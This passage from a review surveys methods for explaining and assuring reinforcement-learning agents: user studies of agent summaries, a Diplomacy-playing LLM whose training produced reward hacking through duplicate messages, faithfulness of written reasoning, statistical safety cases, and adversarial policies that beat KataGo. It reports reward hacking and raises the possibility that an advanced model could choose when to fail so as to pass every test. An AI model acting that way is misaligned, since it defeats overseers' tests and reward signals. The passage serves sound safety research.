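None of the summaries led people to the expected answer about where the third agent needed practice, but the measure is doubtful here. The researchers compared people's answers with the number of deaths in each region. This agent never died in the river in 2,000 test games, because it would not jump in. The study would therefore have counted a viewer as wrong for saying that the agent needed practice on the river, although that answer is right in the ordinary sense.

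### Scenes from unfamiliar states

All of these rules choose from states that the agent reaches by itself. If it always starts in one room and goes straight to its goal, no clip will show what it does in another room. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, address this by moving the agent to new states. They interrupt its run at a random point and let a second policy explore for a fixed number of steps. The original policy then takes over again, and the viewer sees what it does from there. The exploring policy uses only legal moves, so every starting point is one that the agent could reach.

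They tested these *counterfactual trajectories* in a grid of four connected rooms. Each participant watched ten clips from the training environment and then answered ten questions about the agent's behaviour when it started elsewhere. One group saw counterfactual clips, another saw random clips, and a third saw clips containing the states where the agent's choice was most certain. In the first task, people saw the start of a run and picked its real continuation from three videos. In the second, they predicted whether the agent would reach its goal.

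| Clips shown | Correct continuation | Participants | Correct prediction of success | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 10 | 63.2% | 19 |
| Most certain choices | 14.6% | 10 | 64.1% | 17 |
| Counterfactual | 36.4% | 10 | 69.0% | 21 |

People who saw the counterfactual clips did significantly better in the first task, but guessing would have scored 33.3%, so their advantage was mostly that they weren't misled. The other two groups had seen the agent only where it did well. One of the three videos always showed a successful run, and these groups presumably picked that one, although the agent usually failed in the new room. They did worse than they would have by guessing, even though they had seen an accurate sample of the agent's ordinary behaviour.

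In the second task, the groups did not differ significantly. Each agent could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right 75% of the time, which is better than any group did.

The experiment was also an easy case for the method. The researchers programmed the exploring policy by hand to cover the grid evenly, which would be much harder in a large environment. Exploration can only reach states that exist in the training environment. Exploring would not have exposed the CoinRun agent's habit of running past the coin, because the coin stays at the end of a training level whatever route the agent takes.

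### Liking, feeling sure and being right

Studies of explanations often report that people liked an explanation, felt that it helped them understand, or answered questions correctly. These are different results, and an explanation can improve one without improving another, even within a single experiment. In Amir and Amir's second experiment, people chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. The researchers suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

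In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) found a large gap between preference and performance. Their program turns 50 of an agent's runs into written descriptions, which a language model summarises in a few paragraphs. They compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos for three agents that had to find a key and unlock a door: a competent one, a short-sighted one and one that acted at random. The study had 192 participants after exclusions.

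Of these, 75.5% said the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. People also rated the text higher on every scale, including clarity, usefulness and accuracy. They then received either texts or videos and had to match each summary to one of three new clips, each showing a different agent. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. However, people with the text were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent.

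Some participants liked the text because it offered explanations for the agent's odd behaviour, such as turning a corner for no visible reason. But the language model had only a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so its explanations were guesses. Nobody tested them by changing the situation and watching what the agent did.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend that studies also include a group that gets no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action. Without such a group, a good score may just mean that the questions were easy. They also warn that an explanation that leaves people with strong but wrong beliefs can be worse than no explanation.

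Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) put much of this into practice in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people a game situation with an explanation of one agent's behaviour and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind. One kind, a sentence that names the agent's next action, is close to the minimal baseline that Gyevnar and Towers suggest.

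| Explanation | Felt understanding (1 to 5) | Felt ease (1 to 5) | Correct goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of what the agent did after a similar situation in training | 3.56 | 3.23 | 53.0% |
| Sentence naming the next action | 3.50 | 3.06 | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 3.23 | 2.72 | 22.5% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 3.01 | 2.61 | 34.9% |

People felt they understood the sentence about as well as the clip, but they were right nearly twice as often with the clip. They rated the reward forecast lowest, but it came second in accuracy. Most of its advantage came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, which people could recognise by the minus sign because no other agent had negative rewards. For the other three goals, people using the forecast did little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

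People's confidence was a good guide to their accuracy for some explanations but not for others. With the clip, people were right in 60.3% of the answers they felt very confident about and 31.2% of those they felt unconfident about. With the sentence, they were right in only 20.8% of their very confident answers, which is worse than guessing, and 28.6% of their unconfident ones.

These results are the best evidence here that selected scenes can help people work out what an agent is trying to do. The program picked the clip because it resembled the situation in the question, and the clip showed what the agent did next. But even with the clip, only 44 of the 100 people got at least three of the four goals right. The participants mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that hunts energy pills and ghosts more often than they identified it correctly. The participants also had a list of goals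 to choose from, whereas the developers of the CoinRun agent would first have had to think of "go right" themselves.

Selected scenes may help more when combined with other information. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) paired clips of what an agent did with clips of what would have happened if it had chosen differently. They combined these pairs with *reward decomposition*, which splits the expected return into its sources, such as points for speed and for safety. People judged the agents' preferences significantly better with both the clips and the decomposition than with either alone.

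### Experts and lay viewers

Nearly all the participants in these studies were lay people recruited online. Frost and colleagues noticed that many already had assumptions an agent's developer might not share, such as expecting an agent that does well in one situation to do well everywhere. They suggest testing developers, who could also spend more time learning how such agents tend to behave.

It is unclear how much expertise would help. Towers and colleagues tried to predict people's accuracy from their knowledge of AI and of the game, their age, gender and education. Together these explained 22% of the variation in accuracy, and the researchers conclude that no single characteristic predicted performance. With only 100 people, some of that 22% is probably chance. Prior knowledge of AI in an online sample is also very different from experience of training agents, so the result is weak evidence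 about developers.

Admoni and colleagues recruited six experts, all graduate students who had trained agents themselves. The students watched two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. On average, the language model's text covered 81% of the students' points. The students did not all notice the same things. For the competent agent, the text covered 92% of one student's points but only 50% of another's.

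The students also rejected some of the text's claims. For example, all who judged one agent disagreed that it frequently checked for walls. Their judgement is probably a good check on claims about what the videos showed, but they never had to predict what an agent would do next. The lay participants, in turn, never had to write a summary. We therefore can't tell from this study whether the experts understood the agents better or just described them in more suitable terms.

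## What changes when the agent is a language model?

When a language model trained by reinforcement learning negotiates or repairs software, it leaves a readable record of its messages, its commands and often its reasoning. Anyone studying a Pac-Man agent, by contrast, has to infer its aims from its movements.

The terms from the maze carry over with small changes. A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The state is all the text so far, including the instructions, the model's own output and whatever its tools have returned. An action is the next token or, on a coarser scale, a whole message or a *tool call*, which is a command that another program runs. The policy gives the probability of each possible next token. A trajectory is one transcript, and a collection of transcripts replaces the list of visited squares.

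When the agent is a language model, the state is the text so far, which includes the agent's memory unless someone shortens the text. Counting states and actions cannot distinguish a guard robot that alternates between left and right from one that chooses at random if the state leaves out past moves. It can when the state is text, because "left, then right" and "left, then left" are different states.

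Almost no state recurs in a language model's transcripts. Suppose two runs start from the same prompt and, as long as their texts match, have a 95% chance of choosing the same token at each step. Only about 0.6% of such pairs would still match after 100 tokens, and transcripts can be tens of thousands of tokens long. If an analyst counted exact states, two batches of transcripts from the same version of a model would look almost completely different. Analysts therefore have to describe transcripts more coarsely, for example by the topics, phrases or habits they contain. The result depends on that description, much as it depended on the choice of bins for control agents.

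### Two training runs in Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate by message and then move their armies and fleets. Their training algorithm, GRPO, has the model play a group of games from the same starting conditions, then makes the choices from the above-average games more likely. The agent gained 1 point for each supply centre (a key territory) it captured, lost 1 for each it gave up, and earned 0.02 for each message it sent while players were planning moves.

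Yan and colleagues trained the model twice, each time for 25 steps of 128 games, which gave 6,400 transcripts in total. The model improved in only one of the runs. Each transcript is about 50,000 tokens long, so reading them all would take one person roughly eight years of full-time work. They mostly used a sample of 900 from the successful run and tried two ways of finding out what had changed.

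One way used a *sparse autoencoder*, a model that breaks a network's activations x into many features, few of them active at once. It computes a list of feature strengths z and rebuilds the activations from them as x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises strong features, and λ sets the balance. Suppose x is (3, 4) and three features point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two could rebuild x with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. The last could do so alone with a strength of 5, so the penalty favours using it. The autoencoder in this study had about 262,000 features.

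It had learned those features from Gemma 3, a different model from the one playing Diplomacy. Gemma read the finished transcripts, and its features served as labels for the text. An analyst can do this without access to the trained model's weights. But a feature for royal titles shows only that a passage contains royal titles, not what computation in Qwen produced them.

Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each feature appeared in the agent's own output and correlated this with the training step. A language model then described the features that changed most, rated how interesting they were and grouped similar ones. Grouping helped because single features were often too narrow to be informative. One group of four features, related to Napoleon and empire, showed that the agent had increasingly adopted an imperial persona. Two of the four rose sharply at step 13.

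The other method used only summaries. A language model shortened each transcript to about 10,000 tokens, then summarised the shortened transcripts in batches. Another model read the batch summaries and proposed hypotheses, for example that the agent increasingly offered peace just before attacking. The summaries mostly captured strategy over a whole game, while the features captured habits of wording.

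### Do the descriptions help anyone?

Three people who had helped build the training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced each. They judged whether each hypothesis was helpful and whether they could apply it clearly to new examples.

Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses were useful. Three language models read two 250-token passages, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and judged which was earlier, first without a hypothesis and then with one. In a second user study, 32 volunteers did a similar task with 18 of the hypotheses.

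| Source of the hypotheses | Helpful, according to experts | Clear, according to experts | Significantly helped the judges | Volunteers did better than without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 | Not tested |

The experts rated the summaries highest, yet the summaries helped least. In the studies of selected scenes, too, how much people liked an explanation was a poor guide to whether it helped them. But the test also put the summaries at a disadvantage, because a passage of 250 tokens can contain a royal title but will rarely contain both an offer of peace and the attack that follows. Hypotheses from the summaries may therefore fail the test even if they are true.

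Yan and colleagues made the test easier to pass by taking one passage from a place where the feature was active and choosing the other at random. A judge who has read that imperial titles increase with training only has to pick the passage with the titles, and would be right even if the titles were equally common throughout training. The 26 successes therefore show mainly that the descriptions are clear enough to apply. When both passages were random, the features still raised accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 8 in the original test, but Yan and colleagues don't report how many hypotheses were significant in that version.

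The correlations are the evidence that the wording changed, and the researchers checked them for some features by counting keywords. The correlations also call for some caution, because with 262,000 features, some will correlate with the training step by chance.

Without a hypothesis, the volunteers were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. Those who read that the agent increasingly divided the map into "my territory" and "your domain" were right every time, while those who read that it had less and less trouble with the tool for submitting orders were always wrong. A hypothesis about foreign languages raised the judges' accuracy by 34 points but lowered the volunteers' by 28, partly because several of the volunteers' pairs contained no foreign text. Each of these figures rests on about 15 answers at most, so the ranking of individual hypotheses means little. The more informative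 result is that 10 of the 18 hypotheses made the volunteers less accurate, although experts had found most hypotheses of these kinds helpful.

### Repeated messages and repeated diary entries

The features led Yan and colleagues to discover reward hacking. One feature showed that the agent increasingly sent duplicate messages. The reward explains this, since 50 messages earned as much as capturing a supply centre. While investigating this by hand, they noticed that the agent had also begun to write duplicate entries in its private diary, although these earned no reward. A keyword search confirmed both patterns, which rose together.

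Yan and colleagues conclude that reward hacking can spread to similar actions that the reward doesn't cover. This is plausible, and nobody could have found the diary habit in the reward record. To test this explanation, they would have to remove the reward for messages, train again and see whether both habits disappear. They say they left most causal relationships untested.

The features also helped explain why the other training run had failed. The two runs earned similar rewards until step 9, but from step 6 a classifier that used 20 features could tell their transcripts apart fairly well, mostly because of one feature that corresponded to using the tool that ends a phase of the game. The successful agent had learned to use this tool and the other had not. Two runs are too few to show how often such a difference would predict failure. An analyst who saw the runs diverge at step 6 would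 also not yet know which run would fail, unless they understood what the tool was for.

Finally, Yan and colleagues tried to use their findings to change an agent's behaviour. They took a Qwen3 model that had not been trained on Diplomacy and added ten of the behaviours to its instructions, with three examples of each. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, with a reported p-value of 0.006.

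That gain is weaker evidence than it looks. Yan and colleagues report ten games with the extra instructions and ten without. If the spreads they give are standard deviations, ten games per group produce a t-statistic of about 2.06, just below the usual threshold for significance. The published value would fit 20 games per group. They also didn't test equally long instructions with unrelated advice, so any extra guidance about the game might have helped. Two of the ten behaviours, a focus on attacking Germany and a preference for risky openings, match hypotheses from the summaries, so the gain can't be attributed to the features alone.

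### The same tasks before and after training

A simpler approach is to give a model the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning and count what differs. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison from OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project that trains models to work at a computer's command line. An 8-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate a stronger model's transcripts, then underwent reinforcement learning on short Python problems with automatic tests. Both before and after the reinforcement learning, it attempted the same 100 software repairs three times each. None of the repairs was in its reinforcement learning data.

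| Average per transcript | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens marked as thinking | 30.3 | 65.4 |
| Phrases of self-correction | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| Tool calls | 31.3 | 40.9 |
| Tool errors | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Share of tool responses with an error | 31.6% | 35.8% |
| Turns | 40.5 | 53.3 |

The share of successful repairs rose from 23.7% to 35.7%. Raoof and colleagues describe the change as legitimate exploration rather than reward hacking. They argue that an agent exploiting a flaw in how the system reads its commands would not make more failed calls. The share of calls announcing that a task was complete also rose, from 1.9% to 3.0%, which they consider inconsistent with an agent that had learned to stop early for an easy reward.

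The second argument is doubtful, because an agent that stops early would also announce completion more often. The longer transcripts are better evidence against early stopping. The best evidence of a real improvement is that, on tasks it had not practised, the agent solved 18 repairs it had previously failed and failed only one it had previously solved. But these figures rule out only simple kinds of hacking. An agent could explore at length and then write a repair that passes the tests without fixing the fault, and none of the counts in the table would reveal it.

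Some of the differences are also smaller than they sound. Marked thinking more than doubled, but even after training it made up only about 1% of the text the agent wrote. Raoof and colleagues estimated noise by training three nearly identical agents, whose average scores differed by about two points. The gain in successful repairs is well above that. But the estimate covers only scores, so it doesn't show whether a second training run would also have doubled the marked thinking.

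Counting can also correct a general impression. In one passage, Raoof and colleagues say that training replaced loops of thinking and searching with a short routine of exploring, patching and submitting. That may be true of the training problems, but on the software repairs the average transcript grew longer. When a language model compared 30 pairs of transcripts from before and after training, it marked only 8 of the later ones as shorter or as using fewer tools.

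### Following features inside the trained model

Transcripts show changes in what a model writes, but not the changes inside it. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at the trained model's activations. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems and rewarded it only when it gave the right number in a required format, such as between two answer tags.

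They saved 13 versions of the model during training. If each version had its own sparse autoencoder, feature 12 in one would have nothing to do with feature 12 in the next. Du and colleagues therefore trained a single autoencoder on activations from all 13 versions and then kept it fixed. The change in feature f is

Δ(f) = average strength in the last version − average strength in the first

Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the model's output. The features that grew stronger corresponded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, the edges of formulas and the start of new steps. The features that weakened related more to the problem itself, such as its objects and units.

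Du and colleagues tested whether the strengthened features affect behaviour by adding the features' directions to the original model's activations. They graded each answer twice, once requiring the specified format and once ignoring format.

| Version | Correct and in the right format | Correct in any format | Used the right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
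| Original, features added at strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Original, features added at strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |

The model had mostly learned how to present its answers. On one problem, the original model correctly got 7 but left off the tags, so it received no reward. Someone who saw only the training reward would have thought that the model had become far better at mathematics. Adding the features at strength 10 had much the same effect as training, while adding random directions did not.

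How the answers were graded mattered a great deal. In an earlier analysis, Du and colleagues used stronger edits and graded only whether answers were correct, whatever their format. They wrongly concluded that adding the features was useless or harmful.

Longer training did improve the model's mathematics. After 2,000 more steps, 40.8% of its answers were correct, regardless of format, compared with 30.0% for the original model in that test. In a separate experiment with a related model, Du and colleagues took 29 problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. They sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model from before training, and it solved all 29 at least once. At least on these problems, training had apparently made correct answers more likely rather than newly possible.

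The autoencoder leaves about half the variation in the activations unexplained, so it can't show changes in that half. Du and colleagues measured the changes at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they could have missed features that changed only partway through an answer. Strength 10 was the best of the four edit strengths they tried. The edits gave clear results in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but tests on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were inconclusive. Du and colleagues say that adding the features recovers about 80% of the gain from training, but it isn't clear where this figure comes from, since in the table the edited model slightly outperforms the trained one.

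### When a useful feature is not the mechanism

These edits don't show that training works through the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, distinguishes between showing that a feature has a clear meaning, that it is useful for some task, and that the model actually uses it, each of which requires different evidence.

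Researchers changed one language model's answer by editing a direction in its activations that the model had not been using. The direction combined a part that carried the relevant information but had no effect on the output with a part that could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit transferred information from the first part to the second, which let it affect the output in a way it never had before. The opposite mistake is also possible, because removing a feature that a model does use may change nothing if another part of the network can do the same job. When researchers removed the "buzzsaw" feature from a CoinRun agent, for example, the agent still avoided most buzzsaws.

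Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that some measures of interpretability give similar scores to trained networks and to networks with random weights. Analysts should therefore check even a convincing label against new examples, including ones that look similar but should not activate the feature. Sparse autoencoders are also not always the best way to control a model. In a test of steering a model towards a chosen language, a simple average difference in activations scored 84.5, while the same approach with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

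The evidence is stronger for the mathematics model than for the Diplomacy agent, because the mathematics model's features came from the model itself and adding them changed its behaviour in the expected way. The Diplomacy agent's features came from another model's activations, so they could only be labels for its behaviour.

### Which training answers shaped the model?

Researchers can use data attribution to look for the source of a behaviour in the training data, as they did for the driving agent that learned to slow down behind other cars. In language-model training, each record is an answer that the model wrote. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) scores each answer by whether learning from it would also make the model more likely to reproduce a set of good solutions written by people. The score is an inner product of gradients, as it was for the driving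 agent, but with these solutions as the target. The method discards answers with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores, so three remaining answers that score 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

They tested this on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using problems in mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. It did significantly better than ordinary PPO in 36 of 45 comparisons. Llama 3 8B's share of correct answers on school mathematics problems rose from 55.7% to 68.3%. Discarding half the answers at random worked less well, so the scores are informative. But the error estimates seem to come from testing each trained model five times. If so, they leave out the differences between training runs, which were about two points in OpenThoughts-Agent, and some of the smaller gains may be noise.

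As with the robots and driving agents, better training doesn't show that the score for any one answer is accurate. The scores also depend on the solutions that people supply. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in these solutions make the scores worse, and performance fell somewhat when they used only half of the solutions. A valid but unusual answer could also receive a negative score because it differs from them.

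The method is also hard to apply to GRPO, the algorithm behind the Diplomacy agent. GRPO scores each answer relative to the average of its group, which makes it hard to separate one answer's influence from that of the rest. Suppose four games earn returns of 5, 3, 3 and 1. Their average is 3, so they score 2, 0, 0 and −2. If an analyst removes the last game, the average rises to 3.67 and the others score 1.33, −0.67 and −0.67. Two games that had no effect on training now push the model away from the choices it made in them.

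### Is the written reasoning the cause?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning is useful evidence about why they behave as they do, but training also shapes it, so it may not be a direct explanation. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can receive full reward for a correct answer even if the reasoning before it is wrong.

Shu and colleagues found many cases of this. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, check the reasoning behind correct answers to mathematics problems, and its labels matched human judgements in 93 of 100 sampled cases. Among the smallest model's correct answers, the reasoning was flawed in 41% of those with negative scores and 22% of those with positive scores. For the largest model, the shares were 29% and 12%. The filter therefore removed a lot of flawed reasoning but left some in. Most of the flaws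 were skipped steps, which make reasoning hard to check but don't make it false.

Shu and colleagues call such reasoning unfaithful, but they measured whether it is sound. A model could write a flawless derivation after it had already reached the answer, or it could get its answer by following a flawed one. In one of their examples, a man pays $12 for lunch, and everything except his drink costs $10. The model subtracts 12 from 10, gets −2 and then gives the correct answer, 2. It may have found the answer some other way, or it may have followed its own calculation and dropped the minus sign. We can't tell which from the text alone.

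The test for wrong answers comes closer to measuring faithfulness. GPT-4o received the question and the model's written steps, and worked out what answer the steps led to. In mathematics, its answer differed from the model's in at most 3.25% of cases, and never for the three largest models. This agreement would be expected if the model had followed the steps, but also if it had written them to fit its answer.

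Du and colleagues observed a heavily trained model whose average response to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9. It had learned to give only the answer, with no reasoning, and still earned high rewards, probably because it had memorised the answers. On new problems, it continued to write solutions of normal length, so the length of its reasoning on the training problems would have been a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

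In the other case, they removed a small set of features that seemed to support arithmetic. Accuracy on one set of problems fell from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. In one example, the model still wrote what looked like orderly reasoning, but with the wrong numbers, so a reader who skimmed for structure might not have noticed the change.

An agent's statements about its plans are harder to check than its arithmetic. The Diplomacy transcripts include the agent's reasoning, diary, messages and orders, so an analyst can compare a promise to another player with the moves that followed. This comparison can show that the agent broke the promise, but not that it meant to from the start, since a better opportunity may have come up later. A diary entry from before the promise would be stronger evidence of intent, although the agent also filled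 its diary with duplicate entries for no apparent purpose.

A more direct test is to change a step in the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If its answer or action changes accordingly, it was using that step. A negative result is harder to interpret, because a model that has learned to correct its mistakes may fix the altered step.

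## How far can these methods support a claim that an agent is safe?

A developer who wants to deploy an agent has to use evidence about its behaviour to argue that it is safe enough. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long made such arguments in *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

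A safety case links a claim to evidence through an argument. For a warehouse robot that carries parcels past a forklift lane, the claim might be that the robot will not enter the lane in its intended use. The evidence might be 10,000 test runs in which it never did. The argument is that the test runs resemble the warehouse's daily work, that the test software would have recorded an entry, and that the deployed robot runs the same network as the tested one. If any of these assumptions is false, even an accurate test record does not support the claim.

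### What each kind of evidence adds

An expert who examines the network can suggest a cause for the agent's behaviour. Suppose an analyst finds a feature that responds to the yellow paint along a lane, and the robot drives into the lane when she removes that feature. She can then predict that the robot may also enter the lane where the paint has worn away, even if nobody has seen it do so. But another analyst might label the feature differently, as researchers who rated features in CoinRun networks often did. The network may also contain other mechanisms that cause the same mistake.

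Comparing the states an agent visits before and after retraining is a good way to detect changes in its behaviour. If the share of time the robot spends within half a metre of the lane rises from 2% to 6%, safety evidence from before retraining may no longer apply. Analysts who use the same runs, features and bins will get the same figures. But the comparison doesn't explain the change, and if the robot entered the lane only once in 10,000 steps, that would be impossible to distinguish from sampling noise.

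One selected clip of the robot in the lane is enough to disprove the claim that the agent is safe, but no number of clips of it staying out of the lane can prove the claim. A program that picks scenes using the agent's own Q-values may also skip the moments when the agent fails to recognise the danger.

| Evidence | Would another analyst agree? | States the agent hasn't visited | Cause | After retraining |
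|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | Often not | Gives predictions to test | Yes, if changing the feature confirms it | Analysts must find and test the features again |
| Visited-state comparison | Yes, with the same settings | Not covered | Not shown | Quick to repeat |
| Selected scenes | On the clips, but not always on their meaning | Covered only if clips start from new states | Suggested at most | Needs new clips and new viewers |

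Combining all three methods helps less than a reader might expect from the table, because they often draw on the same recorded runs. If every run took place on a dry floor, three reassuring results provide no evidence about how the agent behaves on a wet one.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose the robot completes 10,000 independent runs without entering the lane. If its true chance of entering is p per run, the chance of a clean test is

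(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 0.0003, or 0.03%. A robot with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%. The developer can get this limit quickly by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs.

If an agent completes 10,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million runs. One failure in those 10,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.047%. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million runs would take about 3 million runs without a failure. If each run lasts a minute, a single robot would have to drive day and night for nearly six years.

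The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 10,000 runs cover 100 warehouse layouts, with 100 runs in each, and the layout alone determines whether the robot enters the lane. The developer has then tested only 100 independent cases, and the limit is about 3% of layouts.

The test must also resemble the intended use. Suppose the floor was never wet in the test but is wet in 1% of real runs, and the water makes the robot slide into the lane in half of those. The true failure rate is then 0.5%, about 17 times the limit that the developer calculated. Retraining causes a similar problem, because the limit applies only to the policy that was tested. To claim the same limit for the new policy, the developer has to start counting runs again or show that the change could not affect entries into the lane.

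The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) hopes to prove that certain kinds of training succeed at a rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error tolerance. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed over the data, but the team points out that the worst case for safety is an advanced model that can control when it fails. An agent that fails at random once in 10,000 tasks will mostly fail on routine ones, whereas one that chooses when to fail could pass every test and fail on the task where failure does the most harm.

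### How a superhuman Go program kept losing

In Go, two players surround territory on a board and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

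In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The agent could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to its weights. It trained first against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

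The researchers repeated the attack against the protected program and found a different weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won every game when KataGo played without search and 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a level at which the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. It loses to human amateurs, so it doesn't beat KataGo by playing Go well.

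KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often did not fall until one move before KataGo lost the ring. A tool that monitors an agent's value estimates would therefore probably have flagged the problem too late.

People had played against KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to exploit it by studying the adversary's games, and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without help from a computer.

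### Defences that stopped only the known attack

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version with 32 visits. But after more training against the improved networks, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

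In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's usual type caused the weakness.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
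|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Adapted ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same defence, December 2023 | Adapted ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same defence, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same defence, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
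| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a vision transformer | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, and more search usually helped. After the nine rounds, the newly trained attacker hardly ever won at 4,096 visits. But no defence withstood every new attack, and the successful attackers were often trained with only a small fraction of the computing power used to train the program they beat. The attack that won 91% of games used no rings and instead led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rules then stopped it from recapturing.

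A developer who tests a repaired agent only against the attack that prompted the repair could be badly misled. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack is easy, so a perfect score against an old attack is weak evidence that the agent can withstand new ones. To a human Go player, the rings of stones used in different attacks differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had evidently not learned the general idea.

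Expert analysis helped only after the attack had shown which positions to examine. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in a position with a ring and in another that differed by a single stone. A few channels in one layer responded very differently to the two positions, and training on ring positions had changed the same channels in a similar way. They present this as a lead for further work, not an explanation of the weakness.

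How much this matters for the warehouse robot depends on how the robot will be used. The attackers trained to beat KataGo and had a copy to practise on, but perhaps nobody is trying to push the robot into the forklift lane. KataGo's record was good evidence that it would beat ordinary opponents, but poor evidence about how it would do against an opponent looking for a weakness. A safety case for an agent that faces hostile people therefore needs tests by attackers who can adapt.

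### Blocking unsafe actions

Developers may be able to keep a network from doing harm without understanding it. They can put a separate program, called a *shield*, between the agent and the robot to block any move that is too risky. The rule against early passing was a simple shield. It stopped the passing trick completely, but it didn't protect KataGo's rings, because nobody had yet thought to guard against attacks on them.

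Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to calculate a shield. Engineers first supply a *world model*, which lists the possible states and actions and gives the probability that each action leads to each next state. They also write a safety rule in temporal logic, such as "the robot never enters the lane". A program then works out the risk of each action a in each state s over the next h steps:

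risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1)

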